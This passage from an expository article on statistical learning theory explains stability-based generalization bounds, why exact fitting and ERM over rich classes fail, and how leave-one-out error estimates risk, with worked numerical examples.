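where the average is over the replacement zᵢ′ alone. The predictor fᵢ′ did not train on zᵢ, so gᵢ averages to zero over zᵢ when the other examples stay fixed. Changing any other example moves gᵢ by at most 2γ. Exchanging f for fᵢ′ changes the risk and the loss at zᵢ by at most γ each, so the sum of the gᵢ is within 2γn of n times the gap.

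Each gᵢ then splits into its average given zᵢ and a remainder, hᵢ. The averages are independent because each depends only on its own zᵢ. They also have mean zero and absolute value at most M, so they behave like ordinary sampling error and contribute a term of order M√(p/n) to the gap. The remainders reflect how each zᵢ interacts with the other examples, and they produce the stability term.

To bound the sum of the hᵢ, Bousquet and colleagues group the examples into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about log₂ n levels. When they move from blocks of b examples to blocks of 2b, they average out b more examples in each gᵢ. McDiarmid's inequality limits the effect on one gᵢ to order γ√(pb). Within a block, the b effects are independent once the examples outside the block are fixed, so their sum is of order √(pb) × γ√(pb), or γpb. There are n/b blocks, so the total for the level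 is of order γpn. This bound is the same at every level, so summing over the levels adds a factor of log n.

They asked whether that factor was real or a product of the method.

### Removing the last logarithm

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, a paper from August, showed that it came from the method. For every p ≥ 2,

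‖R(f) − R_emp(f)‖ₚ ≤ 33pγ + M√(2p/n)

With p of order log(1/δ), this means that the gap is at most of order

γ log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If γ is 1/√n, the whole bound now falls like 1/√n.

Their proof handles all the interactions at once instead of level by level. Let H be the sum of the hᵢ. It is enough to bound the average of exp(t|H|) by a constant that does not depend on n, where t is a small constant divided by nγ, because this implies that ‖H‖ₚ is at most of order pnγ.

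They begin with the special case in which each example is just a fair coin flip, εᵢ = +1 or −1. Then hᵢ equals εᵢ times a function of the other flips. For |x| ≤ 1/4, the inequality

eˣ ≤ √(1 + 2x) × exp(4x²)

applies to each thᵢ, and it bounds exp(tH) by the square root of a product of factors 1 + 2thᵢ, multiplied by an exponential of the sum of the squares hᵢ². The squares are the easy part, since standard inequalities show that their sum rarely exceeds order (nγ)².

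A logarithm could return at the product, so Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use a trick there. They write 2thᵢ as εᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ depends only on the other signs. For each i, they draw a number uᵢ uniformly between −1 and 1. They then map each list x of n signs to a new list whose i-th sign is + if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x), and − otherwise. A list x maps to itself with probability equal to the product of the factors (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2. Summing over all 2ⁿ lists shows that the average of the original product equals the expected number of fixed points, which are the lists that map to themselves.

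If the aᵢ were constants, the map would send every list to the same list, which would be the only fixed point. Stability means that the aᵢ vary only slightly from one list to another, so the map is nearly constant. For two lists that differ in s signs both to be fixed points, s of the numbers uᵢ would have to land in intervals with widths of order s/n. The probability of this is small enough to offset the number of ways to choose the s signs, so the expected number of fixed points is below 7 for every n.

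The proof extends the result from coin flips to real examples by drawing two candidates for each place in the training set and flipping a coin to choose between them. Once the candidates are known, only the coin flips are random, so the coin-flip case applies. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the small correction that remains.

In *Algorithmic Stability I*, from November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give a different proof, which weights each pair of examples by the square of its interaction. It yields a similar bound, 31pγ + 4M√(p/n), but covers more situations.

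One extension covers algorithms that are more sensitive to some positions in the training set than to others. Its bound uses the root mean square of the sensitivities instead of the largest. If one position in a hundred has a sensitivity of 0.01 and the rest have zero, the bound uses 0.001 rather than 0.01.

The sampling term also improves, because it now depends on the variance of the returned predictor's loss on fresh examples, which is at most R(f) × (M − R(f)). For M = 1 and a risk of 0.01, the standard deviation is at most 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the worst case. If the risk and γ are both of order 1/n, the whole bound is of order 1/n for a fixed δ.

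In 2023, Xiao-Tong Yuan and Ping Li bounded the gap for algorithms that make random choices, provided that the mean squared change in loss over those choices is small. For most training sets, their result limits the average size of the gap over the random choices, with a stability term of order γ log n × log(1/δ). Under a similar condition, the November paper removes the log n factor and limits the root-mean-square gap, which is never smaller than the average size. Neither result bounds the gap for each individual run.

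### What the bounds say about a million examples

These formulas omit constants that matter in practice. The table applies the explicit versions to n = 1,000,000 and M = 1, with γ = 2β. The first setting is where the 2002 bound failed. In the second, the algorithm is ten times as stable, and the guarantee may fail with probability at most one in a million. The mean-square rows use Chebyshev's inequality, by which a quantity with mean square v exceeds √(v/δ) in absolute value with probability at most δ. The moment rows use Markov's inequality with p = ln(1/δ), which is about 3 in the first setting and 13.8 in the second.

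| Bound on the gap | β = 0.0005, δ = 0.05 | β = 0.00005, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, McDiarmid | 2.45 | 0.53 |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, mean square | 0.24 | 17 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, high probability | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, mean square | 0.019 | 1.5 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, moments | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August, moments | 0.28 | 0.14 |
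| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November, moments | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The August figure of 0.28 is e times the sum of 33 × 3 × 0.001, or about 0.099, and a sampling term of about 0.002. In the same setting, the bound of Bousquet and colleagues is worse than the 2002 bound, although it grows more slowly with n. The factor log₂ n rounds up to 20 and multiplies a constant that is already large. Removing this factor turns a vacuous guarantee into an informative one.

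Even so, the best figure in the first column is 0.019, from the 2018 mean-square bound. That bound has small constants but grows like 1/√δ. This growth hardly matters at δ = 0.05, but at δ = 10⁻⁶ it multiplies the typical gap by a thousand and makes the bound useless. Over the same range, log(1/δ) rises only from 3 to 13.8, so the 2026 bounds are most valuable when a learner needs very high confidence or many guarantees that hold at the same time.

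### Learners that reach the bound

A better proof might still replace γ log(1/δ) with something smaller. To rule this out, one needs an example of a stable learner whose gap is that large with probability δ. In 2020 Qinghua Liu and Zhou Lu constructed a learner with a gap of order γ + M/√n, but only with constant probability, so their result left the dependence on δ open.

Bousquet and colleagues had found functions gᵢ for which the moment bound is tight up to the factor log n. Their functions are built from products of coin flips and can be as large as nγ, so no learner with losses between 0 and M could produce them. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, explains why capping them doesn't work. Suppose each example is +1 or −1 with equal probability, T is the sum of the n examples, and the learner predicts with strength γT. The gap is then γT²/n. With probability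 around e^(−p), T reaches about √(np) and the gap is about γp, as desired. But the prediction then has strength γ√(np), which exceeds M once p passes M²/(γ²n). γp overtakes the sampling term M√(p/n) at the same point, so the cap removes the range of p that the example was meant to show.

Dewasurendra avoids the problem by giving each example an enormous number of independent coin-flip features. For any one feature, the signs in the training set almost never add up to n/4 or more, but with enough features, the chance that exactly one reaches that sum can be set to about e^(−p/2). The learner ignores every feature whose sum is well below n/4. Near n/4, the feature's weight rises gradually with its sum to a maximum proportional to γp.

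This learner is stable because replacing one example changes each sum by at most 2, and so each weight by at most γ. The prediction depends only on the largest weighted features, in a way that keeps small changes in many weights from adding up, so the number of features does not affect stability. The maximum weight also stays well below M, so no capping is needed.

When the signs of one feature sum to at least n/4, at least five-eighths of the training examples have a plus sign for it. The learner lowers its loss on those examples and raises it on the rest, which reduces its training error overall. On fresh examples, plus and minus are equally likely, so these changes average out to zero. This creates a gap between training error and true error proportional to γp. A separate random sign, which the learner cannot predict, adds the sampling term M√(p/n), and a small memory of the training examples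 covers the case of moderate confidence.

By including groups of features for a range of values of p, each four times the last, Dewasurendra makes a single learner work for all confidence levels. Once n is large enough, the gap is at least a constant times

min{M, γp + M√(p/n)}

with probability at least e^(−p), for every p from 1 up to a fixed fraction of n. With p = log(1/δ), this matches the August upper bound.

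The learner is artificial, and its number of features grows exponentially with n. Dewasurendra doesn't claim that every such example must be this large, and stable algorithms used in practice may have much smaller gaps. The result applies to a common argument, in which a researcher proves that a training method is uniformly stable and then inserts γ into a general theorem. Any theorem that uses only γ and M has to keep the term γ log(1/δ). A sharper guarantee needs more facts about the method or the data, such as the curvature of the loss or a limit on the number of features.

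The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen extends the lower bound to every n and every p ≥ 1, with an explicit constant of 1/256. Their learner also checks for rare coincidences among many binary features, in this case a feature that is positive in more than three-quarters of the training examples. The features need only be pairwise independent, so there are at most 2ⁿ possible examples. Together with their upper bound, this shows that the largest value of ‖R(f) − R_emp(f)‖ₚ among uniformly stable learners is of order min{M, γp + M√(p/n)} for all n and p.

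At probability e^(−p), the November results place the worst-case stability term between γp/256 and about 84γp, so the constants in the two bounds still differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

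## Why minimising training error over all functions fails

If the hypothesis class contains every function, and no input appears in the training set with two different labels, the lowest training error is zero. Every function that agrees with the n training examples achieves it, whatever its values elsewhere. ERM over all functions therefore needs an added rule to choose predictions for unseen inputs. Risk depends almost entirely on that rule, which training error can't be used to assess.

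### A rule that memorises

The simplest choice is the memorising rule, which stores every training label and answers 0 on all unseen inputs. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and each label is 0 or 1 according to a fair coin flip. The training error is then 0 and the risk is 1/2, so the gap between them is 1/2 for every sample size n.

Under 0–1 loss, the memorising rule has the same stability as on the papaya island: 0 for hypothesis stability, 1/2 for pointwise hypothesis stability and 1 for uniform stability. The failure shows up in the pointwise value, which equals the gap between training error and true error. Hypothesis stability is 0 because no single example affects predictions on new inputs, but training error measures the rule only at stored inputs, where each example determines its own prediction. The uniform stability of 1 correctly indicates a problem, but it is weak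 evidence because every classifier that reacts to its data has the same value under 0–1 loss. Absolute loss allows a fairer comparison, in which the memorising rule still has uniform stability 1 and the rule that predicts the mean training label has 1/n.

With coin-flip labels, no predictor has a risk below 1/2, so the memorising rule has zero excess risk. Its training error, however, is a poor estimate of its risk. In von Luxburg and Schölkopf's noiseless example, the same kind of rule also predicts far worse than the best predictor.

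### Exact fitting and noisy labels

Changing the answer on unseen inputs can't repair the training error. The argument has four premises:

1. The learner fits its training set exactly, so R_emp(f) = 0 and the expected gap equals the expected risk, E[R(f)].
2. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, and their order doesn't matter. The replace-one identity then equates the expected gap with the average fall in loss at a fresh example when that example enters the training set.
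3. Replace-one uniform stability γ limits that fall, so γ is at least E[R(f)].
4. The labels are noisy, so every predictor has a risk of at least some R* > 0, the noise level.

Together they give

γ ≥ E[R(f)] ≥ R*

for every n. On the papaya island R* is 0.2, so a learner that fits all its papayas exactly has γ of at least 0.2, whether it has tasted ten or ten million. A similar bound holds for removal. At a removed example, f has zero loss, while f₋ᵢ treats the example as fresh and has an expected loss of at least R*. So β is also at least R*.

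A shorter argument rules out uniform stability. If the same input x can have either label, we can replace the training example (x, 1) with (x, 0). An exact fit must then change its prediction at x from 1 to 0, which raises the loss at (x, 1) from 0 to 1, so γ = 1. The longer argument gives a smaller number, but because it uses only an average over training sets, it also rules out average replace-one stability and both versions of pointwise hypothesis stability. It doesn't rule out hypothesis stability, which ignores the loss at the changed example.

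This shows that the learner is unstable, but it may still predict well. The inequality implies only that its risk is at least R*, which is true of every predictor. The rule that stores the labels of its training papayas and otherwise uses the threshold 0.5 has the lowest possible risk, 0.20, and a gap of 0.20 between its risk and its training error. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares two learners that fit almost all of 4,096 noisy labels, on a task where the lowest possible risk is 0.15. A look-up table that takes a majority vote on unseen inputs has an excess risk of 0.001, while the single-nearest-neighbour rule has an excess risk of 0.125.

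An exact fit has zero training error, so the gap between its risk and its training error equals its risk. That risk is at least the noise level, so no valid bound on the expected gap can be lower, whatever theory it comes from. Nikolaou derives this limit for bounds based on how much information a trained model retains about its training examples. Bousquet and colleagues accept the same limit for stability. They suggest that a theory of exact fits would need to exclude training points from the definition of uniform stability and estimate the risk from something other than training error.

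### No free lunch, even without noise

With noise-free labels, R* is zero and the inequality above no longer prevents γ from shrinking. But a learner that allows every possible function still fails, by a simple case of a no-free-lunch theorem.

For any learning algorithm that receives n examples from an input space of 2n equally likely points, there is a noise-free labelling of the points for which the algorithm's expected risk is at least 1/4. The labelling is a function with zero risk, so the algorithm's expected excess risk over the class of all functions is also at least 1/4.

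Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a short proof:

1. Choose the labelling at random, with an independent fair coin flip for each of the 2n points. Then draw the n training inputs and a test input.
2. The training set contains at most n different inputs, so the test input is unseen with probability at least 1/2.
3. If the test input is unseen, its label is independent of everything the algorithm has received. The prediction is then wrong with probability exactly 1/2.
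4. The probability of error, averaged over labellings, training sets and test inputs, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
5. An average of at least 1/4 over labellings requires at least one labelling with an expected risk of at least 1/4.

For that labelling, bad training sets are also fairly common. Let q be the probability that the risk is at least 1/8. The risk is never above 1, and it is below 1/8 with probability 1 − q, so the expected risk is at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since the expected risk is at least 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

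The constant 1/4 comes from the choice of 2n points. With 50n points, at least 98 per cent of inputs are unseen, and the same proof gives an expected risk of at least 0.49. The page *No free lunch theorems* states the general version, in which the expected risk can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 even though the best possible risk is 0. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2025) formalises the theorem from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook so that a computer can check it.

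With n = 10 there are 20 possible inputs, and a test input is unseen with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Averaged over all labellings, every algorithm has an expected risk of at least half that, about 0.30. The memorising rule achieves this minimum, so memorising does not cause the failure. An algorithm that does better than this rule on some labellings must do worse on others.

That exchange can be worthwhile if the learner knows something about the labels. Suppose there are 100 examples on 200 points, and the true labels follow a threshold in the middle. The memorising rule still has an expected risk of about 0.30. Kutin and Niyogi's threshold learner errs with probability at most 2/101, or about 0.02.

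The bad labelling depends on both the algorithm and n. If we fix one labelling of a finite set, enough examples will eventually reveal every label. But on an infinite input space we can always pick another 2n points when n increases, so no sample size is large enough for all distributions at once. This doesn't contradict Stone's theorem about nearest-neighbour rules, which fixes the distribution as n grows and doesn't limit how long the risk takes to approach the best possible value.

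The proof requires only that the class contain every labelling of some 2n points, so it applies to any class whose VC dimension is at least 2n. The proof also shows that the argument about exact fitting does not need noise. If a learner fits every training set exactly, its expected gap equals its expected risk. For the bad labelling this risk is at least 1/4, so the learner's γ is at least 1/4.

### One label in a fitted polynomial

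When one label changes, the memorising rule changes its prediction at a single point, but other exact fits can change everywhere. For any n distinct inputs, exactly one polynomial of degree at most n − 1 passes through all n labels, so fitting it is ERM over polynomials of degree at most n − 1, with zero training error.

The ten papayas need a polynomial of degree 9. Suppose the newcomer made a mistake about the fruit at 0.45, and changes its label from 1 to 0. The other nine labels stay the same. The new polynomial also has zero training error, but the two curves differ widely between the training points:

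| Softness of a fresh papaya | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, original labels | −2.26 | 1.07 | 4.23 |
| Prediction, fruit at 0.45 relabelled | 1.08 | 0.47 | 1.63 |
| Change | 3.34 | −0.61 | −2.60 |

If the newcomer calls a papaya tasty when the curve is above 0.5, the relabelling changes the prediction for a fruit of softness 0.10 from "not tasty" to "tasty". Its neighbours at 0.05 and 0.15 are both "not tasty" in the sample, and the relabelled fruit is much softer. The curve moves more than five times as far at 0.10 as it does at 0.50, which is right beside the changed label. The same relabelling moves the least-squares straight line by only 0.12 at softness 0.10.

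The reason lies in a formula due to Lagrange, which Smith (2006), in *Lebesgue constants in polynomial interpolation*, takes as the starting point of a survey. The fitted curve is

y₁L₁(x) + … + yₙLₙ(x)

where Lᵢ is the polynomial of degree n − 1 that equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other training input. Changing yᵢ by 1 therefore adds or subtracts the whole of Lᵢ. That polynomial has to return to zero at all the other inputs, and with equal spacing it swings widely near the ends of the interval.

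More data makes the swings worse if the degree rises with n. Changing one label near the middle by 1 moves the curve at the midpoint between the first two inputs by 3.3 with 10 equally spaced points, about 700 with 20, and about 300,000 with 30. Trefethen and Weideman (1991) prove in *Two Results on Polynomial Interpolation in Equally Spaced Points* that, when every label may move by up to 1, the largest possible change anywhere on the interval roughly doubles with each added point for large n. Even the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic, around the sixteenth decimal place, can spoil a fit through several dozen points.

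The worst case depends heavily on where the inputs lie. If they are Chebyshev points, which crowd towards the ends of the interval, Smith gives a worst case that grows only like (2/π) ln n. It is about 2.4 for 10 points and 3.1 for 30, where equal spacing gives millions. But a learner whose examples arrive at random can't choose such inputs, and they wouldn't make it uniformly stable anyway. Since Lᵢ equals 1 at xᵢ, the curve there still moves by the full change in the label, as it would in any exact fit. Better spacing only reduces the label's effect on predictions elsewhere.

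### How far a stable rule must depart from ERM

Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded that a uniformly stable algorithm has to "significantly depart from an empirical risk minimizer". Their bounds are nearly the same for training error and leave-one-out error, so they reasoned that the bounds suit only algorithms for which these two estimates are close. They expected ERM's training error to be far below its leave-one-out error. They wrote that a stable algorithm must accept a significant number of training errors, though no more than the noise level, and gets a simpler function in return.

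The replace-one identity turns this into a number. The expected gap is at most γ and the expected risk is at least R*, so

E[R_emp(f)] ≥ R* − γ

If 10 per cent of labels are wrong and γ = 0.01, the learner must misclassify at least 9 per cent of its training examples on average. For a classifier under 0–1 loss, γ must measure average stability. Risk minus training error is also at least −γ on average, so a stable learner whose risk is close to R* also has a training error close to R*. This agrees with Bousquet and Elisseeff's remark about the noise level.

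Whether such a learner departs from ERM depends on the lowest training error that the class allows. Over all functions this is zero, so the learner must depart from ERM by at least R* − γ. Over a small class, ERM's own training error may already be that high. For example, under squared loss, predicting the mean training label is ERM over constants and is uniformly stable. If the labels are pure noise, its expected training error is only a fraction 1/n below the noise level. The 2002 conclusion therefore holds for rich classes with noisy labels, but not for every class.

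Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues study ERM and other rules whose training error approaches the minimum. They prove that three properties of these rules are equivalent if each must hold under all distributions at a common rate: the rule is average replace-one stable, its training error approaches its risk, and its risk approaches the best in the class. In binary classification, ERM has all three if the class has finite VC dimension and none otherwise. ERM over thresholds is therefore stable on average, even though its uniform stability under 0–1 loss is 1.

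The words "all distributions" are essential. In one of their examples, a hypothesis is a finite set of points between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 for any point outside the set. Under a continuous distribution every hypothesis has risk 1, so ERM always achieves the best possible risk. Yet an ERM rule that always returns the training set itself has zero training error and is as unstable as a rule can be.

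If some learner could succeed at a common rate under all distributions, ERM would have a small gap between training error and risk under any distribution where its risk approaches the best in the class. With coin-flip labels, the memorising rule has the best possible risk but a gap of 1/2. This single counterexample is enough, so no algorithm can learn the class of all functions. The no-free-lunch theorem reaches the same conclusion by a different argument.

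A learner can fit its training data exactly and still be stable on average if the labels have no noise and the class is small. Kutin and Niyogi's threshold learner is an example, with an expected gap of at most 2/(n + 1). The conditions are harder to identify for neural networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) examines networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Such a network can contain a stable part and still be unstable as a whole, because later layers can undo the stability unless the stable part is followed by a low-rank layer, whose outputs vary in only a few directions. If the labels are noisy, no condition on the layers can make an exact fit stable at the training example that changes.

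## Estimating error by leaving one example out

Training error is useless for judging an exact fit, but the same n examples can still give a useful estimate of the risk if each one tests a predictor that did not train on it. Leave-one-out error does this by averaging the loss on each zᵢ of f₋ᵢ, the predictor trained on the other n − 1 examples:

R_loo = (1/n) × [ℓ(f₋₁, z₁) + … + ℓ(f₋ₙ, zₙ)]

Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, traces testing on held-out data to Larson's 1931 study of regression, and credits Mosteller and Tukey's 1968 work with an early, clear account of the leave-one-out version.

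On the ten papayas the procedure gives mixed results:

| Rule | Training error | Leave-one-out error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from ERM | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Stored labels, otherwise "not tasty" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stored labels, otherwise threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Majority label, "tasty" if tied | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For the two rules that store labels, the leave-one-out error equals the risk, because the learner treats a papaya it has set aside the same way as a new one. For the majority rule, the estimate is as wrong as it can be. Five of the ten papayas are tasty. Setting aside a tasty one leaves four tasty against five not, so the rule predicts "not tasty". Setting aside one of the others leaves five tasty against four not, so the rule predicts "tasty". The rule is wrong in all ten tests, so the leave-one-out error is 100%, although the rule labels half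 of all papayas correctly.

### The right average, from dependent tests

On average, leave-one-out error is exactly the risk of the same learner with one example fewer. The proof needs no stability:

1. The predictor f₋ᵢ did not train on zᵢ, so zᵢ is a fresh example for it, and E[ℓ(f₋ᵢ, zᵢ)] = E[R(f₋ᵢ)].
2. All examples come from the same distribution, so E[R(f₋ᵢ)] is the same for every i. It is the learner's expected risk on n − 1 examples.
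3. R_loo averages n losses that all have this expected value, so E[R_loo] = E[R(f₋₁)].

Leave-one-out error is biased only because each training run uses n − 1 examples instead of n, and the bias is usually small. For the learner that predicts the mean label under squared loss, expected risk is σ²(1 + 1/n), so leave-one-out error is too high by σ²/(n(n − 1)) on average. With ten papayas and σ² = 0.25, it is too high by about 0.003 on average, whereas training error is too low by 0.05.

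The majority rule also satisfies the identity. If labels are fair coin flips, its true error is one half. A sample of ten is evenly split about a quarter of the time, and leave-one-out error is then 1. In every other sample, leave-one-out error equals the share of the rarer label, which is below one half. These overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly when averaged over samples, but a learner with only one sample still gets an estimate that is too high or too low.

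If the n tests were independent, their average would have a variance of at most 1/(4n) under 0–1 loss. But any two predictors share n − 2 training examples, and each trains on the example that tests the other. For the majority rule near a tie, this makes all the tests fail together.

### How stability controls the error of the estimate

Rogers and Wagner's bound on the mean squared error of R_loo relies on locality only to show that removing one example seldom affects a fresh prediction. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore restated it for any learner with hypothesis stability β and any loss between 0 and M:

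E[(R − R_loo)²] ≤ M²/(2n) + 3Mβ

The proof expands the square into E[R²] − 2E[R × R_loo] + E[R_loo²]. Except for the terms in E[R_loo²] that use the same example twice, each expectation is an average product of losses at two different points. In E[R²] both points are fresh, in E[R × R_loo] one is a training example left out of training, and in E[R_loo²] both are. If removing an example barely changes the loss elsewhere, the three averages are nearly equal, so they nearly cancel because their coefficients 1, −2 and 1 sum to zero. The difference left over is at most 3Mβ. The terms that use the same example twice contribute the remaining M²/(2n).

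For the one-nearest-neighbour rule, β is at most 1/n, so with 1,000 examples the bound is 0.0035, a little over half of Devroye and Wagner's 0.0063.

Training error obeys a similar inequality, but with pointwise hypothesis stability in place of β. In the corrected, replace-one form, write βₚ for the average change in loss at a training example when another example takes its place. Then

E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ M²/(2n) + 3Mβₚ

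Chebyshev's inequality turns both into guarantees for one training set. Each of the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R ≤ R_loo + √((M² + 6Mnβ)/(2nδ))

R ≤ R_emp + √((M² + 6Mnβₚ)/(2nδ))

Bousquet and Elisseeff have 12 instead of 6 in the second bound, because they used their original, removal-based definition.

The memorising rule makes the two bounds differ as much as possible. With coin-flip labels, β = 0 and βₚ = 1/2. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first bound puts the risk at most 0.10 above leave-one-out error. The second allows a gap of 5.5, which guarantees nothing. R_loo is the share of training labels equal to 1, which is typically within 0.016 of the true risk of 1/2. Training error is always 0.

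The order reverses for the majority rule on the same labels, where R_loo has a larger mean squared error than training error. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, calculated the mean squared error of R_loo exactly. It falls only like 1/√n and is about 0.0066 for n = 1,000, nearly all of it from the 2.5 per cent of samples in which the labels tie. The mean squared error of training error is 1/(4n), or 0.00025. Hypothesis stability here is about 0.013, so the general bound for R_loo is 0.038, which is about six times the exact value but falls at the same rate as n grows.

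Ties also explain why √(1/δ) can't be replaced by a logarithm here. The estimate is off by 1/2 with probability about 0.8/√n, and a bound that grew like √log(1/δ) would require this probability to fall exponentially in n. Uniform stability rules out such jumps and gives a logarithm. Under it, the 2002 high-probability bound for training error also holds for R_loo, with the term 2β reduced to β. This difference matters when a learner compares Q methods, such as Q penalty sizes, and needs every bound to hold at once. Elisseeff and colleagues point out that δ/Q then replaces δ, so the Chebyshev bound grows like √Q, while the bound under uniform stability depends on Q logarithmically.

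### A shortcut for ridge regression

Training n times is expensive, but some learners need to train only once. Ridge regression fits a linear predictor f(x) = w·x by minimising

(1/n) × Σ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² + λ‖w‖²

Removing an example from the training set drops its term from the sum but keeps the factor 1/n, so the weight of the penalty relative to each remaining error does not change. Multiplying the objective by n shows that this relative weight is nλ.

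The fitted predictions are linear in the labels, so f(xᵢ) = hᵢ₁y₁ + … + hᵢₙyₙ for some coefficients that depend only on the inputs and the penalty. The coefficient h_ii is the amount by which the prediction at xᵢ moves when its own label rises by 1. The shortcut takes three steps:

1. Train without example i, then put xᵢ back with a made-up label equal to the prediction f₋ᵢ(xᵢ). The predictor f₋ᵢ has no error on this new example and already minimised everything else, so it also minimises the full objective with the made-up label.
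2. The original fit f and f₋ᵢ now come from training sets that differ only in the label at xᵢ. By linearity, f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) + h_ii × (f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ).
3. Subtracting both sides from yᵢ and collecting terms gives

yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − h_ii)

Each leave-one-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h_ii. With a positive penalty, h_ii lies between 0 and 1, so leave-one-out error is never below training error.

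Suppose a model has a single weight w, with nλ = 1, and three training examples with inputs 1, 2, 2 and labels 2, 1, 3. Then w = Σxy/(Σx² + 1) = 10/10 = 1, and h_ii = xᵢ²/10.

| Input | Label | Prediction | Residual | h_ii | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.67 |

Retraining without the second row's example confirms that row. The weight is 8/6, so the prediction at x = 2 is 2.67 and the residual is 1 − 2.67 = −1.67. The training error is 1 and the leave-one-out error is 2.26.

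One weight can't fit these three labels exactly, even without a penalty. Exact fitting needs more weights. Suppose instead that there are four, and that the predictions for three examples are w₁ + w₂, w₂ + w₃ and w₃ + w₄, with labels 1, 0 and 1. As the penalty shrinks, every residual goes to zero and every h_ii goes to 1, because in an exact fit the prediction has to follow its own label all the way. The formula approaches 0/0, but the ratio settles down:

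| nλ | Residual, first example | 1 − h₁₁ | Leave-one-out residual | Training error | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.381 | 1.125 | 0.150 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 1.293 | 0.007 | 1.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0074 | 1.329 | 0.0001 | 1.51 |
| Limit at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.333 | 0 | 1.52 |

Let K be the matrix with entries xᵢ·xⱼ, let I be the identity matrix, and let G be the inverse of K + nλI. The ordinary residual is nλ times the i-th entry of Gy, and 1 − h_ii is nλ times the i-th diagonal entry of G. The factor nλ cancels when we divide the residual by 1 − h_ii, so if K has an inverse, the ratio has a finite limit as λ goes to zero.

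The limit corresponds to the exact fit with the smallest weights, which here is w = (1, 0, 0, 1). Without the first example, the exact fit with the smallest weights is (0, −1/3, 1/3, 2/3). It predicts −1/3 for the omitted example, whose label is 1, so the residual is 4/3, as in the table. Leave-one-out error can therefore still be used for exact fits.

### Sanity checks for ERM

Leave-one-out error can be a worse estimate of the risk than training error, as the majority rule shows. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, asked whether it can be much worse. For a class of VC dimension d, uniform convergence keeps training error within order √(d/n) of the risk, up to logarithms. They wanted the same guarantee for R_loo, and called such a bound a sanity check because most people expect leave-one-out to do better than training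 error.

Hypothesis stability was too strong an assumption for Kearns and Ron's purpose. A class may contain two very different predictors with almost the same risk, and adding one example may make ERM switch from one to the other, which changes the predictions a lot but the risk very little. They therefore assumed instead that removing an example rarely changes the risk by much. They also assumed that the VC dimension is finite and that leave-one-out error rarely falls far below training error.

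ERM over a class of finite VC dimension meets all of these conditions. Uniform convergence keeps its risk close to the best in the class whether or not one example is left out. For the last condition, suppose that f misclassifies zᵢ but f₋ᵢ classifies it correctly. f₋ᵢ makes no more errors than f on the other n − 1 examples, because it minimises errors there. It would then make fewer errors than f on the full training set, which is impossible because f minimises errors on that set. Every training error is therefore also a leave-one-out error, and R_loo ≥ R_emp.

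The rest of the proof treats the two directions separately. R_loo can't be far below the risk, because it is at least the training error, which is close to the risk. Its average is also close to the average risk, so if it is seldom far below, it can't often be far above. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_loo − R| ≤ (8/δ) × √((d + 1)(ln(9n/d) + 2)/n)

This is the rate for training error except for the factor 1/δ, which makes the bound much weaker. For thresholds, with d = 1, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.96, while the uniform convergence bound that Kearns and Ron use for training error is 0.009. Some such dependence on δ is unavoidable. The two constant rules form a class of VC dimension 1, and when the labels tie, the leave-one-out estimate for the majority rule is off by 1/2. Ties can occur with probability of order 1/√n, which matches the bound up to logarithms.

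Kearns and Ron give an example with perfect error stability in which the leave-one-out estimate is always off by 1/2. The inputs are the integers from 0 to 11, all equally likely, and every true label is 0. The learner adds up its training inputs and takes the remainder t after division by 12. It predicts 1 at x if the remainder of t + x after division by 12 is below 6, and 0 otherwise. Each possible predictor is wrong on exactly half the inputs, so the risk is 1/2 for every training set.

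Removing xᵢ changes the remainder to t − xᵢ. When tested at xᵢ, the learner adds xᵢ back and gets t, so all n tests have the same outcome. The inputs 3, 5 and 10 add up to 18, so t = 6 and every test succeeds, but replacing 10 with 9 gives t = 5 and every test fails. Leave-one-out error is therefore either 0 or 1, though its average is exactly right. The class has VC dimension 2, so a small class and a steady risk are not enough to make the estimate accurate. The missing condition is the comparison with training error, which this learner, unlike ERM, can violate. The learner also lacks hypothesis stability, because removing one input can turn its predictor halfway round the clock.

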